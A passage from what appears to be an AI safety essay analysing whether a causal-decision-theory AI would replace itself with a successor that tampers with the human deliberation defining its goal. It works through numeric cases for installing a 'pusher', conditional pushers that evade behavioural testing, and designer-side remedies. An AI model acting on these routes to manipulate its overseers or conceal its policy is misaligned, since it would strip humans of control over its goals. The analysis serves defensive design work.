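Suppose the agent misses this opportunity and considers the same change at t=3. The copy now exists and makes its own decision in another room, so defecting is better by 1 whatever the copy does. CDT therefore recommends keeping CDT, and the agent would even give up as much as 1 to stop anyone from making it cooperate. The copy reasons the same way, so both defect and each gets 1.

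The agent wants the same things at t=3 as it did at t=1, and it has learned nothing surprising in between. Soares and Fallenstein, who worked on AI safety at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain the reversal by a change in the agent's "optimization target", which is its preferences together with its method of constructing counterfactuals. At t=1, the agent maximises its utility across counterfactuals that branch at t=1, and the copy's behaviour varies between them. At t=3, the counterfactuals branch at t=3, and the copy's behaviour is the same in all of them.

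A CDT agent at t=1 can foresee this drift. By its present standard, its t=3 self would pursue the wrong target, so the t=1 agent has a reason to prevent the drift, just as an employer has a reason to write instructions for a successor who might otherwise do the job differently.

### The rule that CDT would install

A CDT agent could deal with drift by adding a separate commitment for every problem it foresees, but it cannot foresee all of them. Soares and Fallenstein work out the general rule it would choose. At time t, CDT recommends that the agent do, from then on, whatever would have been best according to a causal counterfactual constructed at t.

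A policy π is a complete plan that assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. In symbols, the agent installs

$$\pi_t=\arg\max_{\pi}\;E_t\left[U\mid do_t(\pi)\right]$$

where the expectation uses the agent's beliefs at t and do_t(π) means putting the policy in place at t by intervention. If the agent later observes o, it performs the act π_t(o). It does not construct a new causal counterfactual at that point, even where a new one would favour a different act. This is the successor theory, often called son-of-CDT, and t is its cut-off time.

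The successor has left CDT behind, but it has not become either of CDT's familiar rivals. Its choices depend on whether a prediction or copy comes into being before or after the cut-off:

| Problem | CDT | EDT | Logical theories | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb, prediction after cut-off | both boxes | one box | one box | one box |
| Newcomb, prediction before cut-off | both boxes | one box | one box | both boxes |
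| Transparent boxes, million visible, prediction after cut-off | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Copy made after cut-off | defect | cooperate | cooperate | cooperate |
| Copy made before cut-off | defect | cooperate | cooperate | defect |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke | smoke |

The smoking lesion, also invented by Skyrms, has the same structure as the kitten and parasite example. A lesion in the arteries makes people love smoking and also gives nearly all of them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. *Functional Decision Theory* compares two binding offers to a CDT agent, one to take a single box in a future Newcomb problem and one never to smoke. The agent would accept the first, because accepting causes the predictor to fill the box, and reject the second, because accepting has no effect on the lesion. The successor inherits this indifference to mere correlation,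 which distinguishes it from EDT.

The successor differs from the logical theories in how it treats the past. A logical agent takes one box whenever the predictor has modelled its algorithm, however long ago. The successor does so only if the prediction came after the cut-off, because earlier predictions were fixed in the calculation that produced the successor. Meacham gives an extreme case in which the predictor makes its prediction before the agent is born. Even a CDT agent with unlimited power to bind itself then takes both boxes and gets a thousand dollars, because the prediction was made before it could bind itself.

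The closest theory to the successor in the philosophical literature is updateless CDT, which chooses a whole policy by causal intervention without first updating on its observations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* finds that updateless CDT takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem but defects against a twin that already has the same source code. Like the successor, it treats a policy as affecting predictions causally downstream of it and holds everything else fixed.

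The formula has two further implications, though Soares and Fallenstein do not state them in this form. The successor has little reason to change its decision theory again, because the agent's comparison of policies at t already included any plan to do so later, and the successor still uses that comparison. The original CDT agent has a reason to make the change quickly, because it cannot gain by influencing a prediction that someone made before the change. If the argument succeeds for an AI, the change would probably come soon after the AI understood its situation.

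### Replies on behalf of CDT

Many philosophers accept all of this and remain causal decision theorists. In *The Newcomb Problem*, Burgess (2004) divides the problem into two stages, before and after the predictor has gathered the information it will use. Burgess holds that people should commit themselves to taking only one box during the first stage, while they can still influence what goes into the opaque box, but that taking both is rational in the second stage, when they no longer can.

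This is consistent if intending to do something and doing it can call for different reasons. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares Newcomb's problem with the toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a fortune to anyone who at midnight sincerely intends to drink an unpleasant toxin the next day. People have an excellent reason to form the intention, but because the money arrives before the time for drinking, they have no reason to drink once paid.

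James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, holds a similar view, according to *Functional Decision Theory*, which cites a 2015 conversation with him. He and Burgess both accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself against its own later rational choices. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They think a correct theory should endorse its own use, and that if it's rational to commit to an act, it's also rational to behave as though one had committed. The essay *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* instead treats the puzzles as questions about something like cooperating with one's past self, which need not be part of decision theory.

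The strongest support for Burgess and Joyce comes from an example that at first looks bad for CDT. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Schwarz discusses a game devised by Arif Ahmed, a critic of CDT. The agent faces a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains 100 dollars if the predictor expected the agent to take one box. After choosing, but before looking inside, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting "right" wins 25 dollars or loses 75, and betting "wrong" wins 75 or loses 25. The totals are these:

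| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | 125 | −75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | 75 | 75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | 25 | 25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | 175 | −25 |

An agent that trusts the predictor will bet "right" at the second stage, so it ends up on the first or third row. But the fourth row pays $50 more than the first in both columns, and the second row pays $50 more than the third. By choosing sensibly at each stage, the agent follows a plan that is certain to pay less than another it could have identified in advance.

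Schwarz does not count this against CDT, because at each stage an agent directly controls only its present choice and should treat its future acts like another person's. Two people in a prisoner's dilemma may each do as well as they can and still miss an outcome that both would prefer. A single agent making choices at different times can be in the same position.

This is a good defence of CDT as an account of rational choice, but it does little to support CDT as a safeguard. Schwarz adds that treating the two choices as one combined decision is correct if the agent controls both at once. A human at the first stage usually doesn't, but an AI that can rewrite itself does, or comes close, because it can settle the second choice while making the first. Because the AI lacks the limit on control that excuses the human, we can expect it to act on the mismatch that Schwarz asks us to tolerate.

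Meacham examines a more general defence, which he extracts from work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Under this "Binding Principle", a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham rejects the principle. Even if an engineer accepted it, the difficulty would remain, because the defence relies on the assumption that agents who can bind themselves will do so, and an AI that bound itself would end the causal restriction or limit its scope.

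### Cohen's case for starting with CDT

The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen welcomes the replacement. He argues that anyone who can write down the right utility function should give it to a CDT agent, even though the agent may soon stop using CDT.

Cohen begins with a program that can affect the world only through the actions it outputs. He says the best design for such a program is a causal decision theorist. But a program's code can have other effects, for example if someone reads it and treats the AI accordingly. The best code then depends on who will read it and how they will respond, and it may be far from simple, so a human designer is unlikely to find it. A capable CDT agent would look for it, because installing better code has good consequences. It would shut down the program that computes its own actions and start the better one. The successor is therefore by definition the best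 program to run, and designers who want it need only build the agent that will create it.

The successor is best by a causal standard, judged from the moment its parent acts, and only so far as the parent's beliefs are accurate. A critic of Cohen's proposal pointed out that the successor would keep making the wrong choices in Newcomblike problems that were already set up when its parent was created. Cohen replied that the parent's bad choices would matter only for a short time before something better replaced it. He didn't think anyone could affect the causally unreachable parts of reality that most concerned the critic, so he saw no loss in a successor that ignored them.

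Whoever is right about that, Cohen's argument concerns performance. It gives designers a reason to start with CDT, but not to expect the AI to keep it. If his account of the best program is correct, designers also can't inspect the eventual rule in advance, because finding it would require solving the problem they left to the AI.

### The premises and a hypothetical goal

No source applies the instability argument to an AI whose goal comes from a hypothetical deliberation. Some of the argument's premises are more secure than others in that case.

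Such an AI could plausibly change its decision rule even without permission to edit its own code. It might write another program or train another system, then put that system in charge of its affairs. Cohen suggests that we may as well describe all self-modification as an agent creating another agent and shutting itself off.

The premise about future predictions requires more care, because the deliberation itself does not satisfy it. The deliberators may study the AI's program in great detail, but on the definition considered so far, they study a program fixed before the AI began to run. Nothing the AI does to itself later can alter what they find. From a causal point of view, their verdict is like the choice of Meacham's predictor who acts before the agent's birth. The AI gains nothing there by changing its rule, so the incentive has to come from its dealings in the ordinary world. (A CDT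 agent whose goal is a bare number would be as indifferent to this change as to any other act.)

Soares and Fallenstein's copies supply the incentive to self-modify less directly than one might expect, because their agents are selfish. An AI that serves the standard laid down by a deliberation will have copies that serve the same standard, and none of them will care which one holds the resources. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players' payoffs total 4 if both cooperate, 3 if only one does and 2 if neither does. For copies that care only about the total, cooperating adds 1 whatever the other copy does, so CDT recommends it without any self-modification.

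The AI will also deal with parties that have different goals. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI in a prisoner's dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90 per cent accuracy whether it will cooperate. If the programmers cooperate when they expect cooperation and defect otherwise, an AI that remains a defector expects a payoff of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2, and one that becomes a cooperator expects 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The change gains 0.6 per game, provided that the programmers base their prediction on the modified AI. If they rely only on what they learned while building it, a CDT agent expects no gain from the change.

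*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* notes that people rarely meet exact copies or reliable predictors of themselves, whereas anyone with access to an AI's source code or weights can copy or inspect it. An AI pursuing any large goal would have to bargain with people, firms and perhaps other AIs, some of which could examine it first. The premise is therefore plausible for reasons unrelated to the deliberation.

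Schwarz gives a reason to doubt that a different rule would do better across all such problems. In what he calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box if the agent is disposed to take *both* boxes in the original problem, and leaves it empty otherwise. Everyone who faces the demon should take both boxes, but those disposed to take one in the original problem get 1,000 dollars and the others get 1,001,000. If we ignore prediction errors, a one-boxing disposition gains 999,000 dollars in the original problem and loses a million in the revenge version, so it comes out ahead on average only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely.

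A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the two are far from equally common, since people constantly judge others' characters to decide whether to trust them and seldom punish trustworthiness. Schwarz answered that people also care about integrity, reputation and each other, so many of these encounters may not be Newcomblike once one counts everything they value. That answer is weaker for an AI, unless the standard it serves values the same things. The AI also chooses its successor theory by weighing each problem by its probability, including problems that involve revenge, so the theory is not a blanket policy of taking one box. Examples like Schwarz's therefore affect which rule the AI installs more than whether it installs one.

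The remaining question is whether the change is worth its cost. A goal defined by a hypothetical deliberation is intricate, and a mistake while rewriting the program could damage it. Suppose an AI expects to achieve 100 units of value if it leaves itself alone, and foresees twenty dealings in which a new rule would gain it 0.6 each, or 12 in all. If the rewriting has a probability e of destroying everything the AI would have achieved, the change is worthwhile when

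(1 − e) × 112 > 100,

which means when e is below about 10.7 per cent. A competent AI might easily do better than that, and the gains would grow with the number of dealings.

A CDT agent might also find less drastic ways to commit itself. It could keep its decision rule and sign an enforceable contract, or hand over a deposit that it would lose by defecting. Or it could bind itself only in certain situations. Meacham allows for such partial strategies, which fix some future choices and leave the others to the agent's usual method. An AI that can list its important dealings in advance may need only a partial strategy, and would remain a CDT agent everywhere else. The case for a complete replacement is strongest for an AI that expects many predictors, can't tell in advance what they will ask of it, and has no outside party to enforce its commitments.

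## Whether the replacement would tamper with the deliberation

An AI that gives up CDT will not necessarily tamper with the deliberation. It still uses CDT when it chooses its successor, so it judges each candidate by what installing it would cause. If the choice of successor cannot causally affect the deliberation's result, installing one that pushes for the easy goal has a downside and no benefit, so the AI will not do it. If the choice can affect the result, the AI may have a strong reason to install such a successor.

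Soares and Fallenstein derived the rule that a CDT agent would install, and other writers have worked out how that rule treats predictors and copies. Nobody seems to have applied the rule to a hypothetical deliberation. Every step that substitutes deliberators for a predictor is therefore an inference, and the numbers only illustrate that inference.

### What the AI compares

The AI now has to choose between successors, each with its own policy π. Its goal is still the standard v_d that the deliberation lays down, so the expected utility of installing π is

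$$E[U\mid do(\pi)]=\sum_d P(D=d\mid do(\pi))\;E[v_d(W)\mid do(\pi),D=d]$$

For a single act that could not affect the deliberation, the first factor was P(D = d). Whether this also holds for a change of successor depends on how the deliberation works.

The formula judges every candidate by the AI's present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if an agent anticipates the consequences of modifying itself and evaluates the future by its current utility function. An AI that meets this condition won't install a successor that pursues the easy goal and ignores the deliberation. Say such a successor would score 100 if the result is the easy goal, E, and nothing if it is the hard goal, H. If the probability of E is p, the AI expects 100p from this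 successor and 90p + 10 from one that serves whichever goal comes out, so it prefers the latter unless it is certain of E.

In earlier work on sequences of actions, Everitt and colleagues prove that choosing a whole policy at once does not let correlations back into the calculation. A causal agent that intervenes on its entire future policy assigns the same values as one that intervenes only on its next action, because the later interventions provide no extra evidence.

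### A deliberation that the change cannot reach

A "server" is a successor that always serves, and a "pusher" is one that always pushes. Suppose the deliberators know nothing about this particular AI and have only theorems and textbooks about AIs in general. They may conclude from these that a CDT agent with an unwelcome goal tends to install a pusher. If that conclusion influences them, the AI's choice of successor is evidence about D, because the general theory is true of this AI too.

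However, the AI cannot change a theorem by rewriting itself. It uses the same probability p for E when evaluating both candidates, so the pusher has an expected value of 90p + 5 and the server 90p + 10, and the AI installs the server. An evidential AI could install the pusher instead. If the correlation were as strong as in the original example, it would value the pusher at 86 and the server at 19.

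The server also has no reason to start pushing later, when it has learned more, because serving is better by 5 under either goal. If the parent expects some observation with probability 0.2, a policy of pushing after that observation scores 0.2 × 5 = 1 point less than always serving. Pushing after any other observation also lowers the score, so the best policy never pushes, even though the successor has stopped using CDT.

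This assumes that pushing has no other benefits. If a trading partner rewarded AIs that behave as though only the easy goal could satisfy them, the AI might install a pusher to gain the reward. The pusher's conduct would be just as bad for the hard goal, but it would not be tampering, because the AI would not have chosen it for any connection with the deliberation's result.

### Deliberators who read the successor's code

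Now suppose that the AI's goal is whatever people conclude in a deliberation held a year after the cut-off, and that they begin by reading the code the AI is running by then. If the AI has installed a pusher, they read a pusher's code. The probability of E is now 0.9 given do(install a pusher) and 0.1 given do(install a server). The same probabilities tempted the evidential agent, but here they describe an effect of the AI's choice. The AI expects 86 from the pusher and 19 from the server, so it installs the pusher.

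The AI is in the same position as one that can bind itself before a predictor scans it. *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an article on the online reference site Arbital, gives an example in which a CDT agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and the predictor scans it at 8am.

Self-modification makes the AI's threat credible. Suppose the AI cannot change its rule and only chooses between serving and pushing after the deliberators have finished. By then the result is fixed and serving is better by 5, so a CDT agent serves. The deliberators can work this out from its code, so they have no reason to give way. If the AI turns itself into a pusher beforehand, it can no longer back down later, and the deliberators can see that.

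The AI can do better still with a conditional policy, which serves if the result is E and pushes if it is H. If the deliberators respond to this successor as they would to an unconditional pusher, the AI expects

0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 90.5.

It no longer loses utility by pushing when it gets the goal it wanted. This is the same kind of improvement as the conditional commitment in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, and a CDT agent choosing among complete policies would find it.

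The AI gains by installing a pusher only if the deliberators give way. If they would choose E with the same probability whatever code they read, the AI is again comparing 90p + 5 with 90p + 10, and it installs a server. If a pusher's code makes them *less* willing to choose E, the server is better by more than 5. But the AI has to decide before it sees their reaction, and it will install the unconditional pusher if it expects this to raise the probability of E by more than about 5.6 percentage points. Deliberators who intend to stand firm can therefore prevent this only if the AI believes they will.

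### Logical tampering or causal tampering

The AI in this example behaves much like the evidential agent that the causal restriction was supposed to rule out. It makes itself stubborn so that people who study it will choose a more convenient goal. But this is causal tampering, because the AI has changed its successor's code, which is an input to the deliberation. An AI that obeys CDT perfectly would do this. The tampering may be hard to recognise because the AI alters only itself, not the computers or the staff.

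The condition in Everitt and colleagues' paper on self-modification does not prevent this tampering either. The AI meets the condition, since it anticipates the consequences of the change and evaluates them by its current goal, which is to satisfy whatever standard the deliberation returns. It keeps that goal while changing what the deliberation returns.

The remedy is again to define the goal as a mathematical result whose inputs the AI cannot affect. A strict definition would list everything the deliberators receive and fix all of it before the AI starts. If people later held a deliberation that also examined the successor, that would be a different computation, and its result would not define the AI's goal.

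Christiano's 2012 construction is close to this, although his deliberators could still study AIs. They might reconstruct the real AI from the brain's memories of designing it, or from a simulation of the Earth. But the real AI could not alter the data they used if someone recorded the brain before the AI began to act.

Under looser definitions of the deliberation, the replacement could still tamper with it. "What these people would conclude after examining the AI in charge of the world" refers to whatever the AI has become by then, as does any definition that lets the deliberators watch a live record of its conduct. Christiano hoped that the deliberators could steer the AI by watching it reason. Under a strict definition, they can watch a simulation that starts from the original program, but they cannot respond to anything that happens to the real AI and not in the simulation.

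Strictly defining the AI's goal as the mathematical result of a deliberation may not stop it from tampering with a physical run of that deliberation. Suppose people carry out such a run and plan to retrain the AI according to the printout. Retraining towards a different result would stop the AI from pursuing its current goal, so it has a reason to make the printout match its own best estimate of the mathematical result. This is a better motive than wanting an easy goal, but people who trust their own deliberation more than the AI's estimate would still not want the interference.

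### Deliberators who have only the original code

Suppose the strict definition gives the deliberators the AI's original source code. With unlimited computing power, they can work out that the AI will consider replacing itself, which successor it will install and what that successor will do. They may know this as reliably as someone who reads the successor's code. But the AI cannot alter the code they are studying, so it again uses the same p for both candidates and installs a server.

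The closest published case is Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem. An AI researcher obtains an agent's original source code and may threaten the agent with a destructive computer virus. After the researcher takes the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay. If the researcher could deduce from the original code that the agent would do this, the researcher would not attack. Yet the agent does not make the change, because it reasons that the researcher is studying a separate instance derived from the old code, and that rewriting itself now does not control what that instance does. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that neither CDT nor any rule that CDT would adopt gives the agent a reason to resist.

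They present this as a defect, and it is one for an agent facing blackmailers. But it protects the deliberators, because an AI that sees no connection between its own rewriting and the study of its old code has no reason to become a pusher.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* formalises the distinction. In its graph of the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent and its twin compile their policies from the same source code, and a physical intervention on the agent's policy does not change the twin's. In its graph of Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from the agent's policy to the prediction, so the same kind of intervention changes the prediction. Deliberators who read the successor's code are in the predictor's position, while those who read only the original code are in the twin's. The original code influences both the latter group and the successor, but the successor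 does not influence that group.

The protection disappears if the AI interprets the intervention logically, as changing how the source code compiles wherever anyone compiles it. The deliberators' prediction then varies with the AI's choice, and the comparison is again 86 against 19. So the AI must treat installing a successor as a physical event on a particular machine, as it had to treat its ordinary acts.

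It may seem odd that the AI installs different successors for two groups of deliberators who know the same things about it. Arbital makes this point about a predictor who scans the agent at 6am, an hour before it can rewrite itself, and fills the boxes at 9am. The predictor foresees the rewrite and so expects the same program as after an 8am scan. Only the causal route to that knowledge differs, but the CDT agent at 7am arranges to take both boxes after the early scan and one box after the late one.

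The AI need not be mistaken about the consequences. It may realise that deliberators who have its original code will foresee a server and will probably choose H. If it therefore lowers p to 0.1, the server scores 19 and the pusher 14. It would have expected 86 if the deliberators had read the successor's code instead, but installing a pusher cannot make them read that code.

Some people in online discussions have objected that a CDT agent should replace itself with a fully logical agent. They argue that an AI that wants paperclips, for example, cares about the number of paperclips and not about causal reasoning itself. Logical agents do well even when the predictor made its scan long ago, so the objectors see no reason for the AI to write an exception for old scans into its successor.

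The answer depends on how the AI estimates which successor would do better. If the predictor's scan is already complete, the AI holds fixed the probability that the opaque box is full, so it values the exception at the extra thousand dollars. It treats deliberators that have its original code the same way. A fully logical successor would push, and the AI counts that as a loss of 5 points.

The earlier worry about being a watched copy still applies if the deliberators run the original code past the point where the program chooses its successor. An AI that assigns a probability above about 6.5 per cent to being the watched run would install a pusher. The protection is more secure if the deliberators reason about the code without running it.

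### A date or a causal connection

Arbital summarizes the cut-off as a boundary in time. The successor uses logical decision theory for correlations formed after 7am and CDT for those formed before. *Son of CDT*, a shorter article on the same site, instead says that the successor acts as if it controls things that are both logically correlated with its actions and causally downstream of its creation. The two descriptions often agree. Where they differ, the second fits the derivation better, because do(π) changes only what depends causally on the installation.

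Nothing that happened before the change can depend on it, but plenty of what happens afterwards does not depend on it either:

| Basis of the deliberators' conclusion about the AI | Does the change affect it? | Successor installed |
|---|---|---|
| Original code, studied ten years after the change | No | Server |
| Snapshot made one second before the change, studied afterwards | No | Server |
| Textbook that the AI and the deliberators both read after the change | No | Server |
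| Successor's code or conduct | Yes | Pusher |

The date on which a correlation forms does not settle whether the successor would take it into account. Suppose that, a month after the 7am cut-off, the AI and the deliberators learn the same theory of bargaining from a textbook and begin to think alike, so that their conclusions become correlated. The deliberators would have read the same textbook whichever successor the AI had chosen, so the AI's earlier change did not cause the correlation. A successor that maximises the causal formula would therefore ignore it, although one that counted every correlation formed after 7am would include it.

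One group of deliberators might infer from the snapshot what the successor will do, while another observes the successor itself. Even if both groups reached the same conclusion on the same day, the AI would disregard the first group when choosing its successor and try to influence the second. If the first group then checked its inference against the successor's actual conduct, and was willing to change its mind, the AI's choice of successor could causally affect that group's conclusion too.

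The case is more complicated if the AI plans its change before carrying it out. Suppose it decides on Monday to install a pusher on Wednesday, and someone takes a snapshot on Tuesday. The snapshot contains the plan because of the AI's thinking on Monday. But a plan that the AI can still revise doesn't help it. On Wednesday a CDT agent would see that it can't influence the snapshot and would install a server, and the deliberators could foresee this. The AI is like someone in the toxin puzzle who has no reason to drink once the money has arrived. To influence people who will study the snapshot, it would have to bind itself before Tuesday, and that binding would then be the change from which causal consequences are counted.

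For designers, when the deliberation's inputs become fixed therefore matters more than when it runs. If people used only information from before the AI's first modification, they could run the deliberation a century after the last one without giving the AI a reason to install a pusher. But a deliberation that includes an up-to-date copy of the AI is vulnerable even if it runs next week.

### When the successor modifies itself again

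According to Arbital, the cut-off stays the same however many times a successor rewrites itself, so the AI does not disregard more of its past with each rewrite. Any further agents the successor creates keep the moment when the original CDT agent first wrote the code as their cut-off, and they care whether a predictor's knowledge of them is causally downstream of that moment.

The parent chose a policy that already covered any later rewriting, so when the successor considers a new version of itself, it carries out the part of that policy that applies.

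The following timetable shows how much this can matter:

- On day 1, a CDT agent installs its successor.
- On day 5, the deliberators receive a copy of the AI's program.
- On day 10, the AI has an opportunity to rewrite itself.
- On day 20, the deliberators decide, using only the copy from day 5.

On day 1, the parent's choice of what to install still affects the copy. Deliberators who study the copy can foresee what the program will turn itself into on day 10, so the parent gains by installing a successor that will still be a pusher on day 20. On day 10 the successor keeps to that plan, even though nothing it does then can affect the copy.

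A CDT agent that makes no change on day 1 and considers its first one on day 10 installs a server, because the copy already exists and the agent cannot alter it. This agent faces the same deliberators with the same sort of copy as one that changes on day 1, and it behaves differently only because it waited. However, a CDT agent that will face many predictors has a reason to change early, and an early change leaves more of the deliberation's inputs causally downstream of the change. Brain data and source code that people fixed before the AI began to run are safe in either case. Anything they collect while it runs is safe only if they collect it before the first relevant commitment.

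The qualification "relevant" allows for an AI that binds itself piece by piece. It might commit on day 1 to honest dealings with trading partners and remain a CDT agent about everything else. The commitment would set a cut-off for those dealings but would not bind the AI to any policy towards the deliberators, so on day 10 it would still treat the copy from day 5 as something it could not affect. A partial change can therefore leave the AI with several cut-off times, each for a different set of problems.

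### An AI that does not know how the deliberation works

An AI that is unsure whether the deliberation depends on its successor has to weigh the possibilities. It might be unsure because the designers wrote "the AI's source code" without saying which version they meant, or because it does not know whether the deliberators will check their predictions against its conduct.

Let b be the probability that the deliberators' conclusion depends causally on the successor, with the response in the original example. Otherwise the AI cannot influence the result and assigns probability p to E. The two options are worth

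pusher: 86b + (1 − b)(90p + 5)

server: 19b + (1 − b)(90p + 10)

The pusher gains 67 points if the causal link exists and loses 5 if it does not. The AI installs the pusher when 67b > 5(1 − b), or when b is above 5/72 (about 6.9 per cent), whatever the value of p.

If the deliberators are harder to influence, the AI needs to be more confident that the link exists. Let δ be the amount by which installing a pusher raises the probability of E when the link exists. The difference between the two options is then 90δb − 5. With δ = 0.8 this gives the threshold of 6.9 per cent, but with δ = 0.1, b has to be above 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

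These thresholds apply only if the AI must choose between always pushing and always serving. A more flexible successor could find out how the deliberation works and push only if the deliberators had read its code, so it would accept the loss from pushing only when it had something to gain. With δ = 0.8 and b at one per cent, it would be worth 0.67 points more than a server. It would still be worth more for any b above zero, as long as the drawback of the extra code is smaller than the advantage. The successor must also be able to learn which situation it is in before it starts to push. If it can, an ambiguous definition gives the AI some reason to install a successor capable of tampering, even when the AI thinks tampering will probably be pointless.

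### A rule that designers may be unable to check

This analysis describes the policy that an ideal CDT agent would choose, but reveals little about the resulting program. Arbital's short summary in terms of 7am assumes that other parties care only about how the AI behaves. The same article mentions a predictor who fills the box only for agents that take one box because that option comes first alphabetically. An AI that expected to meet such a predictor often would have a causal reason to install code that sorted its options alphabetically. Cohen's argument that the best program depends on who will read it applies here. A real successor might contain many special provisions for particular readers, and designers could not confirm that it was a server by comparing it with a known rule.

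Testing the replacement's behaviour would not settle whether it would tamper with the deliberation. A policy assigns an act to every sequence of observations, and thirty observations with two possible values each allow more than a billion sequences. A conditional pusher behaves exactly like a server until its condition is met. The designers could be more confident if they could prove that the AI could not affect the deliberation's inputs, since it would then have nothing to gain by installing a pusher. But this proof would not show that the AI had built the replacement correctly, because it would be evidence only about the AI's incentives.

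The AI might even prefer an incorrect successor if the correct one were difficult to write. Suppose it has worked out a general logical decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein said nobody had yet formalised satisfactorily. The deliberators have only the AI's original code, and p is one half. A tailored successor, with the exception for old correlations, would serve and score 55, while the general theory would push and score 50. If each also gained 12 points from ordinary dealings, the totals would be 67 and 62.

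If writing the exception adds a probability e of a mistake that destroys everything, the AI prefers the general theory when

(1 − e) × 67 < 62,

which means when e is above about 7.5 per cent. The causal reasoner would then install an agent that engages in logical tampering, although it sees no benefit in the tampering itself. It accepts an expected loss of 5 points to avoid the risk of a worse mistake. A more capable AI would probably have a smaller e, so this danger is greatest for an AI that is able to replace its decision theory but not yet able to do it well.

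## Other ways causal reasoning could be lost: argument, delegation and training

The precommitment argument assumes an agent that follows CDT and changes its decision rule only because the change has good effects. The successor therefore ignores any correlation that its creation did not cause. But an AI might also give up causal reasoning because someone persuades it that CDT is mistaken, or because its goal requires it to defer to others on the question. Or it might never have been a causal reasoner, even if its designers intended it to be one. In these cases, the AI need not ignore correlations that arose before a particular time, so it could care about its correlation with deliberators who have only its original code.

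### Weighing one theory against another

Decision theorists disagree, and an AI that has read their work might reasonably be unsure who is right. Suppose its designers let it assign probabilities to decision theories, as it does to other hypotheses. In *The Evidentialist's Wager* (2021), the philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues argue that an agent in this position should hedge. It should ask how much is at stake between its options according to each theory, weight those stakes by its confidence in the theory, and choose the option with the best total. If q is its confidence in EDT and the rest of its confidence is in CDT, the value of an act A is

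$$V(A)=q\,EU_E(A)+(1-q)\,EU_C(A)$$

In the serve/push example, EDT prefers pushing by 67 points (86 against 19), and CDT prefers serving by 5. An AI that is 90 per cent confident in CDT compares

0.1 × 67 = 6.7 in favour of pushing

0.9 × 5 = 4.5 in favour of serving

and it pushes. It does so whenever q is above 5/72, or about 6.9 per cent. A minority opinion decides the matter because much more is at stake if that opinion is right.

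MacAskill and colleagues are mainly interested in altruists in a world with many similar decision-makers. Suppose a version of Newcomb's problem pays out in lives. The opaque box saves ten people if the predictor expected the agent to take it alone, and the transparent box saves one. With a perfect predictor, taking one box is better by 9 lives under EDT and taking both is better by 1 under CDT, so a hedging agent takes one box if q is above 10 per cent. Now suppose that 99 other agents face the same problem and reason in the same way. Under EDT, the difference grows to 900 lives, because an agent's taking one box is evidence that the others will too. Under CDT it is still 1, because the agent's choice has no effect on the others. The threshold for q drops to 1/901, or about 0.11 per cent.

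An AI with a hypothetical goal would not need a crowd of similar agents to reach this point. A single correlation, with the result of the deliberation, affects the value of everything it does. (This application of the wager is an inference.)

One objection to the wager is that it needs a common scale for the two theories. Comparing their figures directly is natural because they assign the same utilities to outcomes, but someone could instead rescale each theory so that the gap between pushing and serving counts as one unit in both. The AI would then follow whichever theory it thought more likely, and the threshold would be 50 per cent. One could also refuse to hedge and act on the most probable theory. A third objection is that very small probabilities can decide the choice. With a billion correlated agents, a one-in-nine-billion chance that EDT is right would be about enough, which many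 people would take as a reason to distrust the method. These objections may be correct, but they protect the deliberation only if the AI accepts them.

Some arguments that might persuade an AI to abandon CDT don't involve predictors or copies. Arif Ahmed, the CDT critic who devised the two-stage betting game, has another case called Betting on the Past. The agent must choose between two bets on the proposition P that the past was such as to cause the agent to take Bet 2 now.

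| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | win 10 | lose 1 |
| **Bet 2** | win 1 | lose 10 |

The agent can't affect the past, and Bet 1 is better by 9 whether P is true or false, so CDT seems to recommend it. Yet anyone who takes Bet 1 can be sure that P is false and they will lose 1, while anyone who takes Bet 2 can be sure of winning 1. Some defenders of CDT have questioned whether this is a genuine decision problem, and others have amended the theory to deal with it.

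No precommitment could help here, because the relevant facts were settled before the agent existed. An AI that abandoned CDT because of this case would have accepted that correlations between its choices and such facts can be reasons to act. It would then have no reason to ignore deliberators who study a program that was fixed before the AI was switched on.

### Why a settled causal reasoner would not convert

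An AI that simply runs CDT can understand all of this without being persuaded. It evaluates adopting EDT as it would any other act, by what adopting it would cause. Unless future predictors would make the switch beneficial, it has no reason to change. If the deliberators have only its original code, switching would just cause it to push and lose 5 points.

One defender of CDT took this position in an online exchange about AI design, which ended with neither side persuaded. The defender would defect against their own twin. They would rather be the kind of person who cooperates, but saw no way to become that person short of a lobotomy. They could not stop asking why they should cooperate when no choice of theirs can change mathematics. Their opponent agreed that nobody can change mathematics but would cooperate anyway, and compared the defender's argument to that of someone who walks off a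 cliff because the future is already fixed.

Which of these pictures fits an AI depends on how it stores its decision theory. If CDT is the procedure that ranks its acts, the AI could come to believe that EDT is correct and still rank its acts causally, because that belief is not an input to the procedure. If the AI first considers what rationality requires and then ranks its acts accordingly, CDT is only its current opinion. At q = 0.01 such an AI still serves, since 0.67 is less than 4.95, but it will stop serving if it meets an argument that raises q above 6.9 per cent. The argument could do this without correcting any factual mistake, such as an AI's false belief about itself, which a capable AI would probably discard anyway.

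This suggests that designers should build CDT into the procedure. But current language models often reason in words about what to do, and a system that does this looks more like the second kind of AI.

### Letting the deliberators decide

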